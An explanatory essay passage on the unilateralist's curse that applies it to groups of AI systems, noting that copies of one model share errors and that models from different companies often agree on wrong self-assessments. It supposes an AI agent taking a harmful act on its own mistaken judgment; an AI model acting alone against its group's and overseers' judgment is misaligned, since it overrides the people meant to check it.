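Even if each agent is fairly careful, a group of them may not be. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. All of them mean well, but the scientist most optimistic about publishing makes the decision for the whole group.

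Suppose any one of ten agents could carry out a harmful act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the act to be good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With twenty equally careful agents, it is 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that agents in this position give some weight to what the others would do. They might share their evidence, hold a vote, or each require a stronger case before acting alone. If the ten agents acted only when at least six of them approved, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Deference works badly when most of the group is wrong for the same reason. If a drug company's staff all stand to lose their jobs over a falsified trial, a vote among them won't expose it.

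The arithmetic changes for AI systems, because their errors are often not independent. Ten copies of one model with the same information will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the chance that any of them acts wrongly falls back to 10%, but when one does, all ten do, so a vote among them cannot catch the mistake. *Claude's Constitution* warns that consistent mistakes compound because copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

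Using different companies' models may not help much. When the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues predicted before starting work whether they would succeed, they all agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in finished work instead, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared judgments were right.
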